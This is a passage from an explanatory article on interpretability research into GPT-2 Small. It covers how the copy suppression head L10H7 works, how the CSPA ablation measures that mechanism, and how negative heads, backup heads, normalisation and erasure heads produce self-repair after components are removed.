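This was true for 95.72% of tokens. It is a more demanding test than the head faces in use, because a real context contains at most 1,024 tokens and most of them are unrelated to the prediction. (The researchers left out the bias terms in the queries and keys, which made little difference, and scaled all the input vectors to the same length to imitate normalisation.)

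This result might only show that L10H7 attends to any position whose vector resembles the one at its current position, since with tied embeddings the vector that predicts "love" is closely related to the vector for "love" as an input. Some heads in GPT-2 Small do work this way. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit, for example, attend from the second "John" to the first because the same word is at both positions, regardless of what the model predicts.

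The two explanations differ in what the query should represent. A head that matches identical words should do best when the query and key both represent words in the text, whereas a copy suppression head should do best when the query represents a prediction. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with effective embeddings for both the query and the key. They also ran both versions on L3H0, a duplicate token head.

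| Head | Median rank with a prediction as query | Median rank with a word in the text as query |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | about 65 to 80 |
| L3H0 | about 1,900 | 2 |

A rank of 1 means the matching token has the highest score in its row. L10H7 finds the matching token best when the query is a prediction, and L3H0 when the query is a word in the text. The name movers did poorly with every combination of vectors the researchers tried, and their best median rank was 561.

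L10H7's rank in the control is still very high for a vocabulary of 50,000, so its weights have some tendency to match a word with itself. But if the head did only this, using the same vector for the query and the key should have improved its rank, and it made the rank much worse. Effective embeddings also work better than raw embeddings as keys. With the prediction still as the query, switching to raw embeddings as keys worsened L10H7's median rank from 1 to 166.

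These ranks show which token a given prediction favours most, but not how much attention that token will receive. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts in different contexts. The idealised queries and keys also only partly reproduce the head's attention on real text.

### Different forms of the same word

"Prison" and "prisons" are separate tokens, and a language model learns that they are related only through training. Capitalising a word or putting a space before it also produces a different token. A head that suppressed only exact copies would therefore miss many repetitions that a reader would recognise.

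L10H7 often suppresses a word when a different form of it appears earlier in the context. One OpenWebText passage mentions America's private prisons and later continues "the biggest private", where the model was about to predict "prison". L10H7 attended to the earlier "prisons" and lowered the logit for "prison". In a recipe that begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully", it attended to "Wrap" and lowered the logit for "wrapping". The actual next word was "sealing".

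McDougall and colleagues noticed this pattern in the pairs of positions they took from real text. In 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. They wrote rules to identify related tokens, covering capital letters, spaces, plurals, words with a common root, and words that the model splits in different ways. In 90% of those pairs, the most suppressed token was related to the attended token.

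Together with the earlier 78.24%, this implies that the head suppressed the attended token itself most strongly in only about 36% of pairs. In about 38%, it most strongly suppressed a related form of that token. The head therefore suppresses more than exact copies, and the researchers suggest calling the behaviour semantic copy suppression.

The looser version is useful when a word can be tokenized in more than one way, as "Berkeley" can. With a space in front, it is a single token. Without one, as at the beginning of a document, the tokenizer splits it into "Ber" and "keley". In one example, L10H7 attended to "keley" and suppressed the single token "Berkeley" later in the text. An exact match was impossible because that token hadn't appeared before.

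Some of this could happen automatically, since related tokens have similar unembedding vectors and writing against one token's vector also lowers the other's logit. In these cases the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.520. If the head wrote only along the unembedding vector of "prisons", and the vectors for "prison" and "prisons" had equal lengths and this average similarity, the logit of "prison" would fall by only about half as much as that of "prisons". But in all of these cases, the other token's logit fell more than the attended token's. Unless the vectors differ greatly in length, similarity can't account for this, so the OV circuit must write something more than the negative of the attended token's unembedding vector.

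The model's prediction affects where L10H7 attends, but what the head writes from a position depends only on the residual stream at that position. When the head attends to "prisons", it therefore writes the same thing whether the model was about to predict "prison" or "prisons". It can suppress either prediction only by lowering the logits of several forms at once.

However, "semantic" may be too strong a word for this. The rules identify different forms of the same word, and most of them concern spelling. They don't test whether attending to "prison" also suppresses "jail", which has a similar meaning but a different root.

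### The indirect object as a predicted word

Copy suppression explains why L10H7 opposes the correct answer, "Mary", in the IOI task. By layer 10, the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 have already raised the logit of "Mary", which occurs in the context, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head doesn't need to identify the indirect object or even recognize that "Mary" is a name. If the earlier heads had predicted "John" instead, L10H7 should lower the logit of "John", which would help the model.

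To find out what draws L10H7 to "Mary", McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between its attention scores for the two names:

Δs = q · W_QK (k(Mary) − k(John)).

Here q is the residual stream at the last word, and k(Mary) and k(John) are the residual streams at the first mention of each name. All three are sums of the outputs of earlier components, so Δs is also a sum, with one term for each pair of components. The largest terms combined the output of L9H6 or L9H9 in the query with the output of the first MLP in the keys. So the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John" mainly because of what the name movers write at the last word and how the first MLP represents the names.

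The researchers also changed L10H7's query directly by adding multiples of L9H9's output to the residual stream used to compute it, leaving the rest of the head's input unchanged. L10H7's attention score for "Mary" rose as they added more. The score also rose when they added only the part of L9H9's output that lies along the unembedding vector of "Mary". This experiment is stronger evidence than the QK matrix because it shows, in the running model, that predicting a word more strongly increases the head's attention to it.

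The S-inhibition heads seem to influence L10H7 less directly than the earlier patching experiments suggested. They steer the name movers towards "Mary", the name movers predict "Mary", and this prediction causes L10H7 to attend to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads may also affect L10H7 directly, but the largest terms in its attention score come from the name movers.

The head looked harmful on the IOI task because the right name is always in the context, and GPT-2 Small almost always gives it the higher probability. A head that suppresses predicted words from the context will suppress the right answer almost every time. After "All's fair in love and", the predicted word is also in the context but is wrong, so the same head improves the prediction.

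## How much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains

L10H7's weights closely match copy suppression, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the head's effect on real text is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues estimated this by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The test covers only what the head writes directly to the logits, so how much it captures of the head's total effect depends on how much of that effect is direct.

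### Direct and indirect effects

Most of L10H7's effect on loss comes through the direct path. Ablating that path raised the loss by 0.0102, while ablating the paths through later components raised it by 0.0016. But the two ablations changed the model's predictions by almost the same amount, with a KL divergence from the intact model of 0.0030 for the direct path and 0.0032 for the paths through later components.

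KL divergence measures how much a change alters the model's predictions, while loss measures whether the change helps. If the KL values are right, the head changes the predictions about as much indirectly, through later components, as it does directly, but the indirect changes are much less useful. The values also weaken the researchers' conclusion, based on the chart, that KL divergence rises with the loss.

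These two values may be wrong. The same pair appears in an appendix chart for a different comparison, between all of the indirect paths and all except the one through L11H10, so one chart may have the other's labels. A footnote puts L10H7's direct effect on the loss above 0.05, about five times the value in the chart. The gap in loss is large, so the direct path probably still accounts for most of the head's usefulness, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

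### Deleting everything except copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues call their test copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). At each position in the text, the head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each source token it attends to. CSPA handles these vectors separately:

1. Apply the logit lens just before L10H7, and rank the source tokens by how probable the model considers each one as the next token.
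2. Keep the vectors from the top 5% of source tokens, and mean-ablate the rest.
3. Reduce each remaining vector to the part that lies along its source token's own unembedding vector, and keep this part only if it is negative.

For a vector v from source token s, the third step leaves

min(0, v · û(s)) û(s),

where û(s) is the unembedding vector of s, scaled to length 1.

In "All's fair in love and", the predicted word is "love". CSPA replaces the vectors that the head moves from the other words with averages. The vector from "love" has 768 dimensions, and CSPA keeps only its component in the one direction that lowers the logit of "love". If the head also wrote something that directly raised the logit of "war", CSPA would delete it.

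Step 2 restricts the QK side of the head to test whether the head's effect comes from words that the model is predicting. Step 3 restricts the OV side to test whether the head does anything except lower the logits of those words. However, step 2 leaves the head's real attention weights in place, so CSPA has to select "love" as one of the tokens to keep but doesn't have to predict how strongly L10H7 attends to it.

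In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues say they developed this procedure by running a version of it on OpenWebText, looking for cases it missed that clearly looked like copy suppression, and adjusting it until it caught them. This helped them discover that the head suppresses related forms of a word. It also means they partly fitted the test to the behaviour they expected, although the final procedure has so few adjustable parts that overfitting is probably a minor problem.

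### The score

To score CSPA, the researchers compared it with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. They averaged each ablation's KL divergence from the intact model over OpenWebText and calculated

effect explained = 1 − (average KL under CSPA / average KL under mean ablation).

A score of 100% means CSPA leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0% means it changes them as much as removing the head's direct effect does.

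As an invented example, suppose that the three versions of the model give these probabilities after "All's fair in love and", and treat all other words as a single outcome:

| Version | "love" | "war" | Other words | KL from intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Direct effect mean-ablated | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.092 |
| CSPA | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.007 |

The share of the effect explained is 1 − 0.007/0.092, or about 92%. The real score divides one average by another, so completions where the head changes the predictions a lot count more than those where it changes them little.

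McDougall and colleagues ran the two restrictions separately and together:

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Predicted source tokens only (QK) | 95.2% |
| Negative part along the unembedding vector only (OV) | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |
| Both, in the 1% of completions where removing the head changes the output most | 88.1% |

Most of the shortfall comes from the OV restriction. Nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from the few source tokens that the model predicts most strongly, but about a fifth of that effect is lost when CSPA keeps only the suppression of those exact tokens.

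Related words probably explain some of this shortfall. When L10H7 attends to "prisons", it may lower the logit for "prison" more than the logit for "prisons", but CSPA keeps only the part of the head's output along the vector for "prisons". If suppressing related forms counts as copy suppression, 76.9% is too low, and McDougall and colleagues present it as a minimum.

The 76.9% score also makes CSPA's match to the head sound closer than it is. When changes to the logits are small, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of their size, so halving an error cuts the divergence to about a quarter. In the invented example, CSPA reproduces only about 71% of the head's reduction in the logit of "love" but scores 92%. By the same rule, a score of 76.9% corresponds to a typical logit error nearly half the size of the head's own effect, since the square root of 0.231 is 0.48.

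### Scores based on loss

KL divergence also gives little weight to changes in the probability of unlikely words. Suppose that the head lowers a word's probability from 0.02% to 0.01%. If that word comes next, the head has raised the loss by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. CSPA tends to delete such effects because it keeps only source tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability, and the deletion barely changes a score based on KL.

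McDougall and colleagues found signs that this happens in practice. Under CSPA, completions with a large change in loss and almost no KL divergence were more common than the reverse. They therefore also calculated the score from the loss, and got 82% when they averaged the change in loss and 45% when they averaged its absolute value.

The first version lets errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if removing the head changes the loss on two completions by +0.3 and −0.2, and CSPA changes it by +0.1 and −0.1, then CSPA's average change is zero and it scores 100%. On the second version it scores 60%, because its average absolute change is 0.1, compared with 0.25 for removing the head.

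The 82% figure means that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average benefit, since CSPA would leave the loss only about 0.0018 higher than in the intact model. But CSPA often gets the head's effect on an individual completion wrong, as the 45% figure shows.

The 45% and the 76.9% are closer than they look. Absolute changes in loss grow in proportion to the error in the logits, not with its square, so an ablation whose error is about half the size of the head's effect should score around 50%. McDougall and colleagues offer another explanation, that CSPA does badly on the many completions where the head isn't very useful. On the 1% of completions with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute score rises to 73.3%.

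### Completions that the head harms

L10H7 lowers the average loss even though it harms almost as many completions as it helps. Frequent harm is common in the later layers of GPT-2 Small. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than 25% of completions. L9H5 and L8H10, one of the S-inhibition heads from the IOI circuit, are harmful on the majority of completions but beneficial on average, so their gains must be larger on average than their losses.

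Copy suppression explains why the head sometimes harms predictions, because the word it suppresses is sometimes the right one. It doesn't obviously explain why the head helps and harms almost equally often. If the head lowered only one word's logit, every other word would become more likely, so the head would harm the prediction only when the suppressed word came next.

Mean ablation may be part of the explanation. Where L10H7 writes very little, mean ablation adds the head's average output, which could slightly raise or lower the loss. The head may also write small amounts unrelated to copying. Either would produce many small changes that CSPA can't reproduce, which fits its low score on absolute loss.

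### The same test on other heads

If the score measures copy suppression, heads that do something else should score low. McDougall and colleagues checked this by running two versions of the test on every head in layers 9 to 11. One version kept only the negative parts, and the other kept both positive and negative parts. L10H7 scored highest, but many other heads scored above 50%.

0% is therefore a misleading baseline for L10H7's 76.9%. If an ordinary late head scored 50%, L10H7's score would be only a little over halfway from 50% to 100%.

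Some high scores are easy to explain. A copying head that raises the logits of likely words also writes along their unembedding vectors, so it should score well when the test keeps both signs. The test also keeps every head's real attention weights on the selected tokens, which makes a high score easier to reach.

The choice of ablation affects the starting point too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) scored its reconstructions of attention outputs by how much of the loss they recovered relative to zero ablation. It acknowledges that this baseline may be too harsh and recommends also recording the raw losses. A more damaging baseline raises the same reconstruction's score, because the remaining error is a smaller share of the damage. McDougall and colleagues used mean ablation, which is usually milder.

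The two versions of the copy suppression paper address the high scores of other heads differently. In the 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues point to a more destructive test, which recovers much less of L10H7's own effect. In the 2024 version, they say they are working on such tests and expect them to recover less for other heads. Neither version reports another head's score on the more destructive test, so it is still unclear how much better copy suppression fits L10H7 than a typical late head.

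### Reproducing the head's attention

The harder test is to reproduce where L10H7 attends. For each source token, the researchers recalculated the attention score using only the part of the residual stream at the current position that lies along that token's unembedding vector. The head's attention to "love" could then depend only on how strongly the model was predicting "love" and on the key at the position of "love". They left the head's output unrestricted, so this result should be compared with the 95.2% from the QK restriction, not with the 76.9%.

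This version recovered only 25% of the head's effect, as measured by KL divergence. L10H7's effect comes mainly from words the model is predicting, but how strongly the model predicts a word, as read along the unembedding vectors, is a poor guide to how much attention the head gives it.

The worst failures often involved names and other capitalised words. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the reconstruction did. McDougall and colleagues then made two changes:

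- They used the unembedding vectors of all related forms of a word, such as its plural or capitalised form, instead of the vector for the exact token.
- They learned two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one to multiply its attention score and one to add to it.

The score rose to 61%. These numbers were fitted on text separate from the test set, so the improvement isn't simply memorisation. But they let the reconstruction account for which words L10H7 tends to suppress, as well as what the model is predicting. With about 50,000 tokens, this adds about 100,000 fitted numbers to what began as a simple rule.

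In 57 of 6,000 cases, the reconstruction still had a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the intact model, and in 39 of these the model attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues seem to draw two different conclusions from this, writing both that the result clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions and that the failures are probably cases of copy suppression that the reconstruction missed. The capitalised words favour the second reading, though they don't rule out the first. Having only one role would make L10H7 unusual, since *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles.

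### Where the idealised keys and queries fall short

The low score of 25% is hard to reconcile with the analysis of L10H7's weights, where a predicted token matched itself best for 95.72% of the vocabulary. That analysis used idealised vectors as keys and queries. To see how much the real keys and queries differ, the researchers took the 5% of completions where the head was most useful and looked at the two tokens that received the most attention, excluding the start-of-text marker. Their average attention was 0.21.

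When the researchers kept only the part of each token's key input that lies along its effective embedding, the median change in attention was −0.09, and attention fell by 0.19 or more for a quarter of the tokens. The head evidently uses information at the source position that the effective embedding leaves out.

Some of the missing information comes from later processing of the same token. The researchers ran the model with each position attending only to itself and to the start marker, then used the residual stream just before L10H7 as the idealised key. This vector contains what the first ten layers computed about the token, but nothing about the surrounding words. The median change shrank to −0.06 but not to zero, so the context probably matters as well.

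The queries have a similar problem. In many cases, attention fell sharply when they were reduced to their component along the attended token's unembedding vector, so the perpendicular component must also help determine where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues don't know what this perpendicular component represents. In the IOI task, the name movers write it along with the prediction of the name.

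This perpendicular part could mean that L10H7 sometimes attends to words for an entirely different reason. If so, there should be cases where removing it greatly reduces attention but removing the unembedding part makes little difference. Such cases were rare. The two parts tended to matter together, which suggests that both belong to the same mechanism.

In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues say they long believed the unembedding vector was the head's main query input, because every experiment they had run made it look that way. They changed their minds only after projecting the real queries. They call their limited understanding of the query the project's main limitation and suggest using sparse autoencoders to look for the missing information.

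### What the 76.9% means

Given where L10H7 attends, pushing down the words that the model is predicting reproduces 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence. This figure is not the share of completions that involve copy suppression, and it doesn't measure how well the explanation predicts the head's attention. The blog post also applies the figure to L11H10, but the paper reports it only for L10H7.

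*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes completeness (how much of a behaviour the identified components account for) from causal validity (which includes whether they are specific to that behaviour). The 76.9% measures completeness. The high scores of other late heads are a problem for specificity, and a higher score for L10H7 wouldn't solve it.

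Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, criticise interpretability research in general for using measures such as ablation effects to support causal claims without stating the assumptions behind them. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. McDougall and colleagues do much of this with their query test, which tests the assumption that the unembedding vector controls the head's attention. The score drops from 95.2% to 25%, which contradicts the simplest account of how L10H7 finds predicted words but not the claim that it suppresses them.

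Later research has mostly looked for copy suppression elsewhere rather than repeating the measurement on L10H7. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a 2025 reproducibility study, supports general copy suppression as an explanation for heads that promote factual answers.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copy-suppressing head in a small model that sorts lists. That head can't read the output of the model's other heads, so it is hard to see it as correcting a mistake one of them has already made. Its role seems to be slightly modifying the output of the main copying head. A head can therefore lower the logits of copied tokens without first detecting that another head has predicted them, so we can't determine what directs a head's attention just from what it writes.

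## What negative heads do when the copying heads are removed

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit at once, to check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though the name movers write the answer in that circuit.

They then repeated path patching on the damaged model to see which heads now produced the answer. Several heads that had barely contributed before were now the main contributors. The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 had a weaker negative effect on the right answer, and L10H7's direct effect had even become positive.

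Both changes raise the logit difference. In an invented example, a head whose contribution moves from −1.5 to −0.5 restores as much as one that moves from 0 to +1, although the first head still contributes against the right answer.

### No prediction to suppress

Copy suppression explains why the negative heads suppress less when the copying heads are removed. L10H7 attends to "Mary" because L9H6 and L9H9 predict that name, so without them it has little to suppress. Like the later head in the two-head example, it doesn't need to detect the removal.

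To measure how much of the recovery comes from this, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. A component's share of the self-repair is

share of c = (y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i)), summed over all components i after the name movers,

where x is the contribution in the intact model and y is the contribution after the removal. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%.

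The sum in the formula is net of the components that get worse, so the shares of the components that improve can add up to more than 100%. It is unclear which heads the researchers removed. According to the text, they removed all three name movers, but the chart's caption mentions only the two in layer 9, and the chart shows the third, L10H0, among the heads that respond. The 39% therefore probably comes from removing only L9H6 and L9H9, a smaller intervention than Wang and colleagues' knockout.

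A second experiment tested whether the name movers control where the negative heads attend. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. Attention to "Mary" then exceeded attention to the first "John" by an average of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, so the preference for "Mary" had almost disappeared. They conclude that the name movers entirely control the negative heads on this task, which is slightly too strong for L10H7.

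The negative heads could still be suppressing both names when they attend equally to "Mary" and "John". A head that does this lowers both logits, and the two effects roughly cancel in the logit difference, so the 39% would look the same whether or not the heads were suppressing the names.

Copy suppression also doesn't fully explain why L10H7's direct effect became positive. With nothing to suppress, the effect should only shrink towards zero. The head may now lower John's logit more than Mary's. "John" occurs twice in the sentence, and the attention test measured attention only to the first occurrence, so the head's total attention to "John" could be higher than its attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

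### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues named the heads that took over the backup name movers. They chose eight, all with a direct effect above a 2% threshold after the knockout and none already in another group. The cutoff was arbitrary, and the eight heads behave quite differently in the intact model:

- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like ordinary name movers.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both.
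- L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly copies that name.
- L9H7 attends to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying the name, but the appendix describes it as writing against it.

L9H0 and L9H7 can't be responding to the loss of the name movers. They are in the same layer as L9H6 and L9H9, and heads in one layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other heads' outputs. Their outputs must therefore be the same before and after the knockout. Any change in their measured effect has to come from the later MLPs and the normalisation, which path patching recomputes.

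The backup heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond, and McDougall and colleagues found evidence in the weights of how they do it. They used all 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, they calculated how strongly the later head would attend to each name if the name mover had copied a particular one, then ranked the copied name among the 141. A rank of 1 means that copying a name makes the later head attend to that name the most, and a rank of 141 means that it makes the head attend to that name the least.

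| Later head | Median rank of the copied name, for the two layer 9 name movers |
|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative) | 1 and 1 |
| L11H10 (negative) | 1 and 1 |
| L10H2 (backup) | 138 and 139 |
| L10H10 (backup) | 136 and 138 |
| L11H2 (backup) | 141 and 141 |
| L11H9 (backup) | 39 and 106 |

Random ranks would have a median of about 71. The negative heads attend to a name because the name movers have copied it, whereas most of the backup heads attend less to it for the same reason. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less, and the backup heads attend more to it and copy it more. L11H9 doesn't fit this pattern well, so the explanation may not cover all eight heads.

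The third name mover, L10H0, has ranks of 112 and 140, so it also tends to avoid names that the layer 9 heads have copied. It therefore seems to be partly a backup head.

### Why a model would have backup heads

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be responsible. This training method randomly sets some of a model's activations to zero, which can favor backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which DeepMind trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2 Small.

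Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many components gradually improve the model's prediction of the next word, and several heads in different layers can do the same job. The earliest of these heads does the job and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead.

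Two of Rushing and Nanda's observations support this hypothesis for names. First, the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when no heads are removed, so they don't act only as replacements. Second, the backup heads began to copy the name when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The hypothesis predicts this, because that earlier stream doesn't yet contain the name movers' output.

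Rushing and Nanda also found heads whose output inhibits them. In GPT-2 Medium, multiplying L21H1's output by three and adding it to the head's input reduced the head's direct effect. However, the hypothesis doesn't seem to apply to every kind of head. They say that, anecdotally, the model does not appear to repair the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or of heads that attend to the previous token.

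### The signal in the queries

In the simplest version of this explanation, later heads respond to the prediction of "Mary", which the name movers write along Mary's unembedding vector. McDougall and colleagues tested this by splitting the name movers' output into components parallel and perpendicular to that vector.

For both L9H6 and L9H9, the parallel and perpendicular parts each contribute to the difference in L10H7's attention between "Mary" and "John", with the perpendicular part contributing slightly more. So removing the name movers takes away the prediction of "Mary" and also something else that makes L10H7 attend to the name.

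The backup heads barely seem to use the prediction. The researchers changed the outputs of the name movers and L10H7, and let only part of the resulting change reach the later heads' queries, keeping the normalisation at its original scale. Leaving out the part along Mary's unembedding vector made little difference to what most backup heads contributed. In another experiment, they added multiples of L9H9's output to the backup heads' queries, expecting attention to "Mary" to fall steadily as they added more. Adding only the part along the unembedding vector did not produce this trend.

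The backup heads must therefore get most of their signal from the perpendicular part. That part could be the "job done" signal that the iterative inference hypothesis requires.

### When L10H7 is the head removed

L11H10 also suppresses copied words, so it can make up for the loss of L10H7. Without L10H7, the prediction reaches L11H10 at full strength, and L11H10 suppresses it more. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues' knockouts of the two heads.

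McDougall and colleagues looked for the same interaction in ordinary text. Ablating all of L10H7's indirect paths stops its output from reaching later components but preserves its direct effect on the logits. L11H10 should then suppress words that L10H7 has already suppressed, so the model should suppress them too much. This ablation raised the loss by 0.0016. When the researchers kept the path from L10H7 to L11H10 intact and ablated only the other indirect paths, the loss rose by 0.0008.

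About half of L10H7's indirect effect on loss therefore involves L11H10. The KL divergence was almost the same in the two runs. This surprised the researchers, and it is hard to explain if the path to L11H10 matters this much.

"Self-repair" is an awkward name for this on the IOI task, where L10H7 suppresses the correct answer. When L10H7 is removed, L11H10 restores some of that suppression, so the model does worse than it would without the compensation.

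### Self-repair on ordinary text

The IOI results come from one kind of sentence in one small model. Rushing and Nanda looked at individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after removing a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Removing a head with a negative direct effect should give negative self-repair, as with L10H7 and L11H10.

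When each head was resample-ablated in turn, for example on a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect for many heads in the later layers. This self-repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For head L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

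Individual cases can therefore vary a lot around an average such as the 39%. IOI sentences are also unusually uniform, which probably makes the repair look more orderly than it is on ordinary text.

### Repair by the final normalisation

Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP at all. Components that predict the same word tend to write in similar directions, so removing one of them usually makes the final residual stream smaller. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the original scale and S′ is the scale after removing a head in the last layer, with nothing else after it,

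Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of this, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on L11H2 in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation tends to shrink the residual stream the most, so the choice of ablation affects the measured amount of self-repair.

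Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. The paper's introduction describes this as 30% of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. The calculation also limits the value for each token to between 0% and 100%, which removes the cases where normalisation made things worse. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

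Normalisation should matter much less on the IOI task, because a small change of scale barely affects a logit difference. Ahmad and colleagues also measured a difference between answers, using a task where models judge statements true or false. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. The two estimates are compatible if most of the 30% comes from measuring a single large logit.

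### Neurons and layers that erase less

MLPs can oppose a prediction in much the same way as negative heads. Rushing and Nanda call it erasure when a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote, and anti-erasure when removing the earlier component makes the later one cancel less. The negative heads show anti-erasure when the name movers are removed.

To look for compensation in single neurons, researchers removed L10H11, an attention head in Pythia-160M that comes just before the final MLP. They found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation on each of the tokens where that MLP compensated most. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal, even though the MLP as a whole usually raised it.

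A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. But the important neurons vary from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. So there is no obvious counterpart among the neurons to L10H7, a single head that suppresses words in almost any text.

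This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the negative heads, because the researchers picked the neurons whose effect rose the most, which favours neurons that started out negative. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel out, so the few neurons with large changes are only part of the response.

*The Hydra Effect* studied the same behaviour in whole layers. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's top prediction. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

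Many of the late MLPs lowered the logit of the top prediction in the intact model. When the researchers removed an attention layer that supported this prediction, these MLPs lowered the logit less. For removals in the middle of the model, this change and the response of later attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed most of the repair after early removals, but the MLPs' share grew as the removed layer got later, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for nearly all of it.

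MLPs can't attend back to an earlier word, so lowering the top prediction is not unique to copy suppression.

*The Hydra Effect* uses a simple model to show why removal alone can't distinguish erasure from backup. Suppose an early component writes x, a later one writes f, and the output is x + f. If f always equals −x, the output is zero with or without the early component. If f is zero when the early component is present and supplies the missing value when it is removed, the output is the full value in both situations. Removing the early component doesn't change the output in either case, so an investigator also has to know what the later component wrote before the removal. L10H7 and L11H10 resemble a partial version of the first case, and the backup heads resemble the second.

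### Heads that clear space in the residual stream

A head that has nothing to do with predicting words can also have a negative direct effect. It may be clearing space in the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues suggested. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found heads that seem to do this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model.

They tracked how much of an early head's output remained in the residual stream as later layers added to it. If a is the residual stream and b is the head's output, the remaining fraction is

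(a · b) / ‖b‖².

For L0H2, a head in the first layer, this value stayed close to 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 (counting from zero), where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91% of its output.

To test whether these six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers removed L0H2's output from the heads' value inputs, which determine what a head moves, and changed nothing else in the model. The fraction remaining after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading L0H2's output.

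Direct logit attribution is misleading here. It makes L0H2 appear to support or oppose particular words, because the head's output happens to point partly along their unembedding vectors, and it makes the erasing heads appear to do roughly the opposite. Across 30 samples of the model's training text, their attributed contributions had a correlation of −0.70.

One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution suggests that L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top", but its measured contribution barely changed when Janiak and colleagues gave it 300 unrelated texts as input. The head's output was much the same whatever the text, so it can't depend on identifying "bottom" as the right answer. An investigator who looked only at this prompt could easily mistake the heads that erase L0H2's output for negative heads that suppress "bottom".

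Removing the earlier head wouldn't distinguish erasure from copy suppression, because the erasing heads write less without L0H2, just as L10H7 suppresses less without the name movers. A better test is to change the later head's query and value inputs separately. The erasing heads in GELU-4L read L0H2's output through their values and write its opposite. L10H7 responds to the name movers mainly through its queries, and reads "Mary" from the earlier position where the name occurs. In the TransformerLens patching experiment, L10H7's attention pattern mattered and its value vectors hardly did, which is good evidence that the head isn't simply clearing away the name movers' output.

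Janiak and colleagues recommend combining attribution with patching, and testing a head on prompts with different right answers, since accidental contributions should average out. They studied only one head's output in one small model, so it is still unclear how common this kind of erasure is.

### Opposition that exists before the damage

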